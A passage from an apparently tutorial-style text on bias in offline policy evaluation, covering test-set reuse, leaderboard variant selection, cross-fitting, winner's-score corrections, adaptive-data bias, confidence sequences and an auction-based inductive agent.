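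The analyst scored only 1,001 policies, but the last one could have been any of $2^{1000}$ votes, one for each pattern of swaps. Putting $2^{1000}$ into the formula gives a margin of 0.19, which covers the error. If every policy may depend on the exact scores of all earlier ones, the margin after 1,000 submissions rises to 0.68, and the guarantee is nearly useless.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on machine learning competitions and proposes a leaderboard that resists it. The leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step. To see why this helps, suppose a simplified version shows the analyst only the highest score so far, rounded down to a multiple of 0.05. That number never falls and can rise at most 20 times, which limits the possible histories. Over 1,000 submissions, these histories can lead to at most $\binom{1020}{21}$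 different policies, and the margin is 0.072 instead of 0.68. The attack also stops working, because the displayed score reaches 0.50 within a few submissions and stays there, so the analyst can't tell which later guesses were lucky.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits the information differently. An analyst asks a program for the average of some quantity, and the program compares the training average with the test average. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the test rounds. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test average with random noise added. The test set is used up after a set number of these noisy answers. Both methods require someone to control access to the test rounds, because an analyst who has the file can compute exact scores.

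### What happens in a search for good settings

Most learning programs have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. People usually train a policy with each setting and keep the policy that scores best on a validation set, a part of the log held out from training. Saito and Nomura tested this method in a simulation with ten actions, yes-or-no rewards, and 1,000 rounds each for training and validation. The search tried 1,000 settings, using the scores so far to choose the next one. It scored each policy with an importance-weighted average, which is correct on average for any fixed policy.

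The best validation score kept rising with every logging policy tested. When the logging policy was mediocre, the value of the selected policy hardly changed. When the logging policy already achieved 97% of the best possible value, the search started from it and ended with a clearly worse policy, even though its validation score was much higher. Replacing importance weighting with another common estimator gave similar results.

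A search that picked settings at random reached lower validation scores. Its policies were just as good, however, and better than those of the adaptive search when the logging policy was nearly optimal. Saito and Nomura explain this by splitting up the value lost. Writing $e(\pi)$ for the error $\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)$ and $\pi^*$ for the best available policy,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[e(\hat\pi)-e(\pi^*)\big]-\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big].$$

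A better search increases the last bracket, but that helps only if the error in the first bracket doesn't grow as fast. In the simulation, the adaptive search more often tried settings whose policies had greatly inflated scores.

An extra set of rounds that the search never used would have revealed the inflation, but it would not have improved the selected policy. To select a better one, Saito and Nomura score each policy by a lower confidence bound and mix it with the logging policy, giving the logging policy more weight when it seems hard to beat. This prevented most of the loss in the simulation. On data from a fashion retailer, the improvement was tiny, from an estimated 0.005199 clicks per recommendation with the usual search to 0.005214.

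Programs that learn sequences of decisions can reuse the same data many times in one training run. They estimate the value of each action in each situation, change the policy to favour actions with high estimates, and then estimate the new policy's values from the same data. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) explain that if the data cause the same errors at every repetition, a policy's estimated value is its true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along its path. The errors then act like extra rewards, and each repetition moves the policy toward situations where they are large and positive.

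One study measured the effect of reusing data by training a simulated running robot and following 1,000 pairs of situations and actions. Running the current policy three times from each pair gave a rough estimate of the pair's true value. The values estimated during training were too high. Estimates fitted from scratch on independent data did not have this upward bias, so fresh data removed the effect of reuse. The new policy was still hard to evaluate, though, because the squared error of these estimates tended to grow as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data.

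Reusing the data also affected how good the policies were. On one hopping task, a program that improved the policy only once scored 83.3, while one that kept improving it on the same data scored 54.2. But when the running robot's data came from random actions, the repeated version scored higher, 16.3 to 6.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that repetition helps when the data include enough of the available actions to keep the errors small.

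### Leaderboards

People who read a model's score on a public leaderboard usually didn't choose the model, and they may not know how many versions its developer tried. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers to their question. It computes each model's score from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from wins and losses.

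*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could publish the score of the variant they preferred without revealing the rest. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard.

Their simulations suggested large gains, but their two figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for choosing the best of ten variants and about 50 for the best of twenty. In a real test, which is easier to interpret, they entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

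Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies' scores overlap, and that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. In its own simulation, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers' simulation mixes chance errors with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find a better model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

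The objection about real differences is correct, since only chance errors cause selection error. But overlapping ranges don't show that selection is harmless, because this kind of chance variation is what inflates the selected score. The identical copies' scores had ranges of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies with independent errors would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear from their headline numbers, and the inflation depends mainly on how many votes each variant gets before the developer chooses.

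Votes cast after a developer has chosen which variant of a model to release act as a fresh test set. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes remain in the average, an equal number of new ones only halves the inflation. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply by LMArena did not address the main point, that developers could pick the highest-scoring variant and withdraw the others without publishing their scores.

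*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this bias also persists on private benchmarks, because it comes from chance variation in the sample of questions.

Outsiders usually can't correct for hidden variants, because they don't know how many there were or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many variants a developer could have tried before a published lead over a given competitor stops being statistical evidence. This number depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. For instance, if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, a lead might still count as evidence with 17 hidden variants but not with 27. In the paper's illustrations, 27 correlated variants raise the lead needed as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

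That correlation is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen compared five versions of one model on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319 maths problems. When all the questions were pooled, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90. On a leaderboard that weights the two benchmarks equally, the versions' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46, and 91% of the chance variation came from the smaller benchmark.

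They also checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three had statistical support, even before correcting for selection. Chance error alone therefore makes the order of most neighbouring models there doubtful. Yang and Chen's method also requires a fixed set of variants, so it gives no guarantee if a developer used the benchmark's scores to build new ones.

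### Cross-fitting

Setting rounds aside for testing leaves fewer for learning, but cross-fitting uses every round for both. The analyst divides the log into parts called folds, for example five, fits a policy or an outcome model on four of them, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The effect on the inflation depends on whether the analyst refits the policy each time or only the outcome model.

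Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compares the two. In the problem Li studies, an organisation can treat only a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer, and picks those with the highest estimated benefit. The estimator starts from an outcome model and uses the recorded rewards to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r\big(x_i,\pi(x_i)\big)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

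Here $\pi(x_i)$ is the action that the policy picks and $w_i$ is the importance weight. The method is called doubly robust estimation.

In Li's experiments, the inflation got worse when the policy was learned from all the data and only the outcome model was cross-fitted, so that no record's prediction came from a model fitted to that record. The average error rose from 0.18 to 0.25 on simulated data and from 0.24 to 0.28 on IHDP, a benchmark with real background data and simulated outcomes.

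The policy favours people who did well partly by luck. Suppose a customer received an offer with a propensity of 0.5, and her reward was 1 unit higher than usual by chance. A policy learned from her record will tend to give her the offer. An outcome model fitted on data that include her record might predict 0.6 units of this excess, leaving a residual of 0.4. The correction divides the residual by the propensity, which doubles it, so her luck adds 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4 units to the total. If the model is fitted without her record, its prediction includes none of the excess, and the correction adds 2 units.

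Cross-fitting the policy itself does avoid reuse. For each fold $j$, the program learns a policy $\hat\pi_{-j}$ from the other folds and scores it on fold $j$. Averaging the scores over $K$ folds gives an estimate of

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}V(\hat\pi_{-j}),$$

which is the average value of $K$ policies. The organisation will usually deploy a different one, learned from all the data. The estimate therefore shows how well the learning procedure tends to do with slightly less data, and not what this particular policy is worth.

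The average value of the policies learned across folds can differ from the value of the policy the site deploys. Suppose the help site uses five folds, and the program learns "always B" (worth 0.60) four times and "always A" (worth 0.50) once. The average value is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. If the program then learns "always A" from the full log, the site deploys a policy worth 0.50. The estimate of 0.58 is right for the learning procedure but 0.08 too high for that policy. The same problem arises with a single split if the site retrains on all its data after the test. The site can avoid it by deploying the exact policy it tested.

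In Li's experiments, the cross-fitted estimate was close to the true value of the policy learned from all the data. It was 0.017 too high on the simulated data and 0.019 too low on IHDP. Across eight sets of simulated outcomes, cross-fitting the policy reduced the error in estimating the procedure's value by 58% to 92%. However, seven of the eight used the same background data, and Li created all the logs artificially, with known propensities. On three datasets from randomised trials, there was no material upward bias to remove.

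### Correcting the winner's score instead

An analyst can also use all the data both to choose a policy and to score it, then correct the score for the fact that the policy was chosen for scoring highest. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops this approach. It bases the correction on how the winner's score would vary across datasets in which the same policy wins, rather than across all possible datasets.

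For independent, normally distributed scores, the calculation is short. The winner's score must be at least as high as the runner-up's, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below that point. If the winner has a score of $x_1$ with standard error $\sigma$ and the runner-up has a score of $x_2$, the lower bound at confidence level $1-\delta$ is the value $v$ that solves

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x_1-v)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((x_2-v)/\sigma\big)}=\delta.$$

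Setting the right-hand side to 0.5 instead gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low when this policy wins. The results below are for a winning score of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.02.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.600 | 0.566 |
| 0.58 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| 0.59 | 0.579 | 0.478 |

Without any correction, the lower bound would be 0.567. A clear winner therefore needs almost no correction, while a narrow winner gets a very low bound. If the site used half its data for choosing and half for scoring, the standard error would rise to 0.028 and the lower bound would be 0.047 below the test score, however close the candidates were. Splitting gives a tighter bound in the two close cases and a looser one when the winner is far ahead, but choosing from half the data also makes the site more likely to pick the wrong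 policy. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also propose a hybrid method whose bound never falls below a slightly stricter version of the bound that covers all candidates at once.

The correction requires scores that are right on average and close to jointly normal, and good estimates of their standard errors and correlations. These conditions are doubtful for importance-weighted scores that depend on a few heavily weighted rounds. The correction also requires a fixed list of candidates and a known rule for picking the winner, because, as *SOTA or Luck?* notes, each selection procedure needs its own derivation. An analyst who tried policies for weeks, dropping some and adjusting others after seeing their scores, could hardly write down such a rule. An untouched test set works even then, because its guarantee does not depend on how the analyst arrived at the policy.

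## How can the choice of test rounds make a bad policy look good?

An untouched test set can still mislead if different policies face different rounds in it. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which luck plays no part. In each round, an agent sees a set of numbers between 0 and 1, picks one, and receives that number as its reward. The agent compares two policies. The first, "take the maximum", picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above one half, or the largest number in the set if none is above one half. The second policy never does better than the first, and it does worse whenever the set contains two different numbers above one half.

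Suppose half the rounds offer 0.1 and 0.4, and the other half offer 0.6 and 0.9.

| Policy | Reward in low rounds | Reward in high rounds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the maximum | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Rival | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

If the agent tests "take the maximum" only in low rounds and the rival only in high rounds, the policies score 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. The agent adopts the rival, expects 0.6 per round, and gets 0.5. More tests on the same schedule would produce the same two scores, so this error is a bias.

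The log can be used to correct only one of the scores. Both policies take 0.4 in low rounds, so the log records what the rival earns in every kind of round, and the rival's average over all rounds is its true value of 0.5. But the agent never took 0.9, so the log has no record of what "take the maximum" would earn in high rounds.

### Fixed schedules and random tests

The agent could instead test one policy in even rounds and the other in odd rounds. This works if low and high rounds are as common among even rounds as among odd ones. If every even round is low and every odd round is high, the agent gets the same misleading scores as before. The agent could try to give both policies the same mix of rounds, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which features of a round matter.

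They claim that every deterministic procedure for choosing which policy to test is biased in some decision process. They call this easy to show and leave out the proof, but the idea is simple. Someone with a copy of the procedure can predict which policy it will test in each round, even if it uses past rewards and the current context, and can make the rewards high for one policy's tests and low for the other's. They claim only that such a process exists, not that it is likely. But this kind of bias can also arise without an adversary. A help site that tests one policy on weekdays and another at weekends may be comparing different visitors.

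Tossing a fair coin in each round to decide which policy to test removes this bias. On average, each policy then gets half the low rounds, half the high rounds, and half the rounds with any other feature, including features nobody thought of. Randomised controlled trials rely on the same idea. Some chance error remains, but unlike the bias, it shrinks as the number of tests grows. With 100 tests of each policy, the standard errors would be about 0.025 for "take the maximum" and 0.01 for the rival, both small compared with the 0.15 difference in their values.

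The coin must be independent of the rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that computer programs can almost always meet this condition in practice. To predict a program's random choices, an adversary would need to know its exact internal state and any unpredictable input the program uses, such as a video stream.

However, random testing can also fail if the rewards depend on the probability of each choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such a case, based on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent takes option 1 with probability $p$, option 1 gives a reward of $0.25+p/2$, and option 2 gives $p/4$ more. An agent that tests the options with a fair coin sees rewards of 0.5 for option 1 and 0.625 for option 2. Yet always taking option 1 gives 0.75, compared with 0.25 for always taking option 2, and more tests with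 the same coin would not reveal this.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the example to argue against judging agents by their regret. They are also uneasy about basing a theory of rational choice on independent randomness. Their own agent instead compares rewards with each policy's earlier estimates.

### When past rewards decide how much testing a policy gets

Even when all rounds are alike, a score can be biased if earlier rewards determine how many tests a policy gets. Suppose the help site tries out an article that solves half of all problems. If the first visitor says no, the site drops the article, and its average reward is 0. If the first visitor says yes, the site shows the article once more, and the average is then 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The expected average is

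$$0.5\times 0+0.5\times 0.75=0.375.$$

With the opposite rule, the site stops after an initial yes and shows the article again after an initial no. The expected average is then $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.25=0.625$. This rule makes good luck at the start permanent, while a second visitor's response dilutes bad luck, which is the reverse of what happens under the first rule.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that covers both rules. Let $v$ be the article's true mean reward, $N$ the number of times the site shows it, and $\bar r$ its average observed reward. Then

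$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r]-v=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar r,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The formula holds because the total reward $N\bar r$ has an expected value of $v\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, even when past rewards determine when testing stops. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[\bar r]\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ from both sides gives $\mathrm{Cov}(N, \bar r) = (v - \mathbb{E}[\bar r])\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. In the example, the site shows the article 1.5 times on average. The covariance is 0.1875 under the first rule, so the bias is −0.125, and −0.1875 under the second, so the bias is +0.125.

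Learning programs often behave like the first rule, because they show an article more often when it has done well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under two conditions, each option's average reward in the data is, on average, equal to or below its true value. The first condition is that raising an option's average, with everything else unchanged, never makes the program switch away from that option. The second is that when the program doesn't pick an option, that option's past rewards don't affect which other option it picks. Several common methods meet both conditions, including the greedy method, which always picks the option with the highest average so far.

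For example, suppose the site shows articles A and B once each, then shows the third visitor whichever did better, or A if they tied. Nie and colleagues derive exact formulas for this case. If the true values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the expected averages are 0.425 and 0.54, so both articles look worse than they are.

But Nie and colleagues prove this only when the option and the number of rounds are both fixed in advance. If the site adopts the article with the higher average after three visitors, breaking ties with a coin toss, the winner's expected average is 0.74, but its expected true value is only 0.56. The winner's average is therefore 0.18 too high in expectation, even though the average for each article, taken alone, is too low in expectation.

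Shin and colleagues therefore call the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners. They separate three ways rewards can influence the result. If higher rewards lead to more tests of an option, its average tends to be too low. If higher rewards make the experiment stop sooner, or make the analyst more likely to report that option, its average tends to be too high. Each of these findings assumes that rewards don't affect the other two decisions.

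The effect of stopping can be large. If the site shows an article worth $v$ until the first yes and then reports its average, the expected result is $v\ln(1/v)/(1-v)$, which is 0.77 for an article worth 0.6 and 0.26 for one worth 0.1. Shin and colleagues also simulated a test that alternates between two options and stops when the first is clearly ahead, or after 200 rounds. On average, the first option looked too good and the second too bad, even when they were equally good.

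When rewards affect several of these decisions, the direction of the bias depends on a quantity that equals $1/N$ for an option if the analyst reports that option and 0 otherwise. The reported average tends to be too high if raising any single reward of an option can only increase this quantity, and too low if it can only decrease it. Using this test, Shin and colleagues proved that lil'UCB, a method for finding the best of several options, always overestimates the winner's value on average. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the options differed more, because the method then stopped after fewer rounds.

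### Why recorded propensities remove the bias

An ordinary average divides by the number of times the site showed an article, which depends on past rewards, while the importance-weighted average divides by the total number of rounds. If that total is fixed in advance, the score remains right on average even when the logging policy keeps learning during data collection.

To see why, let $H_{t-1}$ be everything recorded before round $t$, and let $\mu_t(a\mid x)$ be the propensity that the logging policy sets for that round. For a policy $\pi$ fixed in advance, define the weighted error

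$$D_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\mu_t(a_t\mid x_t)}\,r_t-V(\pi).$$

Given $H_{t-1}$, the logging policy's rule for round $t$ is fixed, so the propensities cancel as they did with a constant logging policy, and $\mathbb{E}[D_t\mid H_{t-1}]=0$. The running total $D_1+\dots+D_t$ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is its current value. It starts at zero, so its average over all possible logs of any fixed length is zero. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) give this proof for single options in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*. The errors need not be independent, and usually aren't, because early rewards affect later propensities.

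For instance, suppose the site shows an article worth 0.5 to its first visitor. It then shows the article to the second visitor with probability 0.9 if the first said yes and 0.1 if the first said no. The ordinary average is 0.40 in expectation. In the weighted average, a yes from the second visitor counts as 1/0.9 if the first said yes and 1/0.1 = 10 if the first said no. The second round therefore contributes 0.5 on average in both cases (0.9 × 0.5/0.9 after a yes and 0.1 × 0.5/0.1 after a no), so the expected score is 0.5.

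The same correction works for the agent that picks numbers. Suppose it tests "take the maximum" with probability 0.9 in low rounds and 0.1 in high rounds, and tests the rival otherwise. The ordinary averages approach 0.45 for "take the maximum" and 0.58 for the rival, which still puts the policies in the wrong order. To correct this, the agent divides each reward by the probability of the test that produced it, adds up the results for each policy, and divides each sum by the total number of rounds. The estimates then approach the correct values of 0.65 and 0.50. So the tests don't have to be equally likely, as long as the agent sets and records their probabilities before it sees the rewards.

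The proof also requires overlap in every round, which the greedy method lacks because it gives every option but one a probability of zero. The proof also assumes that the policy's value does not depend on earlier actions. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, allow contexts and rewards to depend on earlier contexts, but not on the actions the logging policy took. Otherwise, the value they estimate would depend on which actions that policy happened to take.

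### The variance problem

In the two-visitor example, the weighted score varies a lot. If the first visitor says no, the score is 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the other 5%.

Hadad and colleagues show that adaptive logging can also invalidate the usual error bars, which are valid only if the score is roughly normally distributed. They consider a trial of two equally good options, each chosen with 50% probability in the first half. In the second half, the option with the better average so far is chosen with 90% probability. Even after a million rounds, an option's weighted score does not follow a normal distribution.

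This happens because a round's variance is inversely proportional to its propensity. In the paper's example, rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, so a round with propensity $e$ has a variance of $1/e$. For the option that leads at halftime, the variance per round averages (2 + 1.11)/2 = 1.56. For the other, it averages (2 + 10)/2 = 6, which makes its standard error about twice as large. Since the options are equally good, chance decides which one leads. The score's distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and a longer trial doesn't change that.

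Their remedy is to give each round an additional weight $h_t$, based only on earlier rounds. If $\Gamma_t$ is the importance-weighted reward in round $t$, possibly corrected with an outcome model, the new score is

$$\frac{\sum_t h_t\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

In the simplest version, $h_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$, where $e_t$ is the option's propensity in round $t$. Each round then contributes about the same variance to the numerator, whichever option was leading. In a long experiment, the score's error divided by its estimated standard error is approximately normal, so the usual error bars work again. The weighting adds a small bias, because the denominator now depends on past rewards, but this bias disappears as the experiment grows. The propensities can fall toward zero, as long as they don't fall too quickly.

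Hadad and colleagues tested these weights in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds. Intervals based on ordinary averages contained the true value far too rarely when the options were similar or equally good. Intervals based on the new weights contained it about as often as they should, even when the worst option had received only about 50 tests. But the ordinary average often had a smaller typical error, especially when the options differed clearly, so an analyst who wants a good guess and doesn't need valid error bars may prefer it.

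*Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) gives approximately normal estimates for adaptive experiments with contexts. According to the paper, the resulting intervals are only approximate in finite samples, and trying many comparisons remains a risk.

### Stopping at any time

These intervals are valid only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, even when propensities are recorded. In the first stopping example, the site always shows the same article, so every importance weight is 1 and the expected average is still 0.375. The total error when the site stops is zero on average, but dividing it by a number of rounds that depends on the rewards introduces a bias.

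Checking an interval and collecting more data if it is inconclusive raises the chance of a misleading result. For a normally distributed average, checking an ordinary 95% interval at ten equally spaced points during data collection gives about a 19% chance that at least one interval misses the true value, compared with 5% for a single check.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every round, and with a stated probability all of the intervals contain the true value. For a lower bound $L_t$, the requirement is

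$$\mathbb{P}\big(L_t\le V(\pi)\text{ for every }t\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

An ordinary lower bound gives this guarantee only when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives it for all numbers of rounds at once, so its bound is valid whenever the site decides to stop, whatever the reason.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. To test whether the value could be as low as $v$, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the weighted rewards will exceed $v$. After $t$ rounds, the gambler has

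$$K_t(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(w_ir_i-v)\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before round $i$. The bet must be less than $1/v$, so that the gambler can't go into debt. If $v$ is the policy's true value, each bet is fair and the gambler's wealth is a martingale that never becomes negative. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the site can therefore reject any $v$ against which the gambler has multiplied the starting money by 20. The lower bound is the smallest value that it cannot reject.

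In the original ten-round log, "always B" had two weighted rewards of 5 and eight of 0. Suppose the site had decided beforehand to use $\lambda=1$ in every round. For $v=0.05$, the gambler ends with $5.95^2\times0.95^8\approx23.5$, so the site rejects that value. For $v=0.10$, the gambler ends with about 15, too little to reject it. The lower bound is about 0.07, which is far below the true value of 0.6 but above the −0.94 that the simple fixed-sample method gave on the same log.

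The bound is valid for any bets set in advance, but some bets give a much tighter bound than others. With $\lambda=1$ in every round, the lower bound for "always B" would settle near 0.21, because the gambler loses money in the long run against any higher $v$. Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend making the bets smaller as the log grows, and smaller still when past weighted rewards varied widely. Their method can also use an outcome model to reduce the variance. In their simulations, relying more on the model made the intervals narrower late in the experiment but wider at the start.

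Waudby-Smith and colleagues' method requires known propensities and rewards between 0 and 1, but not a limit on the importance weights. They describe a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights for that treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000. A method based on the largest possible weight would produce very wide intervals, whereas the width of their intervals depends on how much the weighted rewards vary.

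With a confidence sequence, a company can keep its current policy running while it evaluates a new one, and switch as soon as the new policy's lower bound exceeds the current policy's value. The new policy's score at that moment still tends to be too high, because the company stopped when the results looked good. The lower bound is therefore safer to report.

Protection against early stopping usually makes the intervals wider. In simulations by Hadad and colleagues, an earlier kind of confidence sequence for ordinary averages was often wider than the approximately normal intervals. But that kind does not require propensities, and it works even when the program picks options deterministically.

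The betting method also assumes that the policy's value stays constant. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly after 1,000 rounds, and the intervals no longer contained the average value so far. They therefore provide another confidence sequence that remains valid for that average however the value changes. But if a policy is worth 0.6 for 1,000 rounds and 0.3 for the next 1,000, its average value is 0.45, and a valid lower bound of 0.40 would be above its current value.

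## Can an agent avoid overestimation when it picks its own tests?

Random testing and recorded propensities both require randomness that is independent of the rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues developed a standard of rational choice that doesn't require this randomness. An agent that meets the standard can pick its tests by a fixed rule, and in the long run its estimates still don't exceed its rewards on average. The standard compares each reward with a number stated before the reward arrives, so it doesn't require comparing two policies that faced different rounds.

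In each round $t$, the agent chooses from a finite list of options, which can change between rounds and can depend on its earlier choices. As before, $e_t$ is its estimate and $r_t$ is the reward it receives, both between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for options the agent doesn't choose.

Defining such rewards causes trouble when the environment can predict the agent. For example, one option might always pay 0.5, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, takes the first option, and 0 otherwise. No agent can know both payoffs and always take the larger. If it takes the first option, the second pays 1, which is more than 0.5. If it takes the second, that option pays 0, which is less. The rewards the agent actually receives are still simple, because it gets 0.5 if it takes the first option and 0 if it takes the second.

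The theory must also cover agents with limited computing power. Suppose an agent can take 0.6 or bet on the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so it prescribes only working out the digit. That is probably impossible in practice, and a sensible agent would take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask what an agent should learn from a long series of such choices.

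### Estimates, promises and records

The cumulative overestimation after $T$ rounds is $\mathcal{L}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$. The first part of the standard is the long-run condition given earlier, that the agent does not overestimate on average. Estimates that are low enough always meet this condition, so the standard needs a second part that keeps them from being too low.

That part concerns hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends one option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$ for it, again between 0 and 1. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where $h_t>e_t$, meaning that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get. A test set $M$ for the hypothesis consists of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The record of the hypothesis on those rounds is

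$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the hypothesis's record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. So to cover a hypothesis that it rejects infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it, and the total shortfall in those tests must grow without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent for a class of hypotheses if it does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class. The class could be all programs that run within a certain time, or all neural networks with three layers.

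To see how the two parts work together, suppose the agent can take a known amount $x_t$ in each round or bet on a remote binary digit of π. In round $t$ the bet pays digit number $2^t$, so computing the digits soon becomes impractical. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises $x_t$. Its record is 0 on every test set, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must eventually estimate at least $x_t$ in every round. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests pay 0.5 on average and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must therefore also come to estimate at least 0.49, and the same goes for 0.499 and every other promise below 0.5. (A promise of exactly 0.5 would not force this, because its record would wander by chance and the agent could keep rejecting it during deeper and deeper dips.)

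If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent's estimates must approach at least 0.5 when the amount is 0.3 and at least 0.7 when it is 0.7, for an average of at least 0.6. Since the agent does not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. To do that, it must bet when the amount is 0.3 and take the amount when it is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. An agent that can't predict the digits can't average more than 0.6, so the estimates also can't stay clearly above 0.5 and 0.7 in more than a vanishing share of rounds.

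Without coverage, an agent may never find out about a better option. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 post by Garrabrant, considers an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 units of money. The agent forms its expectations with a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing time. It may not learn to take the 10, because it never observes what an untaken option would have paid, so nothing corrects a mistaken belief about that option. Under the coverage requirement, the agent would have to try the 10 if a hypothesis recommended it and predicted its true payoff.

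### An auction among the hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one. Their agent holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has a balance of imaginary money, called its wealth, which starts at 0. A round goes as follows.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and states the winning bid as its own estimate.
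3. The agent subtracts the bid from the winner's wealth and adds the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, whether it won or not, receives a small allowance.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always gives a reward of 0.4, and promises 0.4. Hypothesis 2 recommends an option that always gives 0, and promises 1. In round $n$ their allowances are $1/n$ and $1/(4n)$. Both bids are 0 in round 1, and we assume hypothesis 1 wins the tie. From then on it always has enough wealth to bid 0.4. By the start of round 4, hypothesis 2 has collected 0.458 in allowances, so it wins that round with a bid of 0.458 and receives no reward. It must then rebuild its wealth from shrinking allowances, which takes about five times as long after each loss. In the first 10,000 rounds it wins only rounds 4, 18, 88, 434 and 2,148. The agent forgoes a reward of 0.4 in each of these five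 tests, or 2 in total.

The accounts also give a bound on overestimation. Each round changes the total wealth by the allowances paid out plus $r_t-e_t$, because the winning bid is the agent's estimate. If $A_T$ is the sum of all allowances up to round $T$, the total wealth is then $A_T-\mathcal{L}_T$. No account can fall below zero, since a bid never exceeds the wealth behind it and rewards are never negative. Therefore

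$$\mathcal{L}_T\le A_T .$$

The allowances must meet two conditions. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount over time, and the total given to all hypotheses, divided by the number of rounds, must go to zero. As an example, Oesterheld and colleagues give hypothesis $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the total after $T$ rounds is then about $1.645\,(\ln T+0.577)$.

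| Rounds | Total allowance | Largest possible overestimation per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 0.085 |
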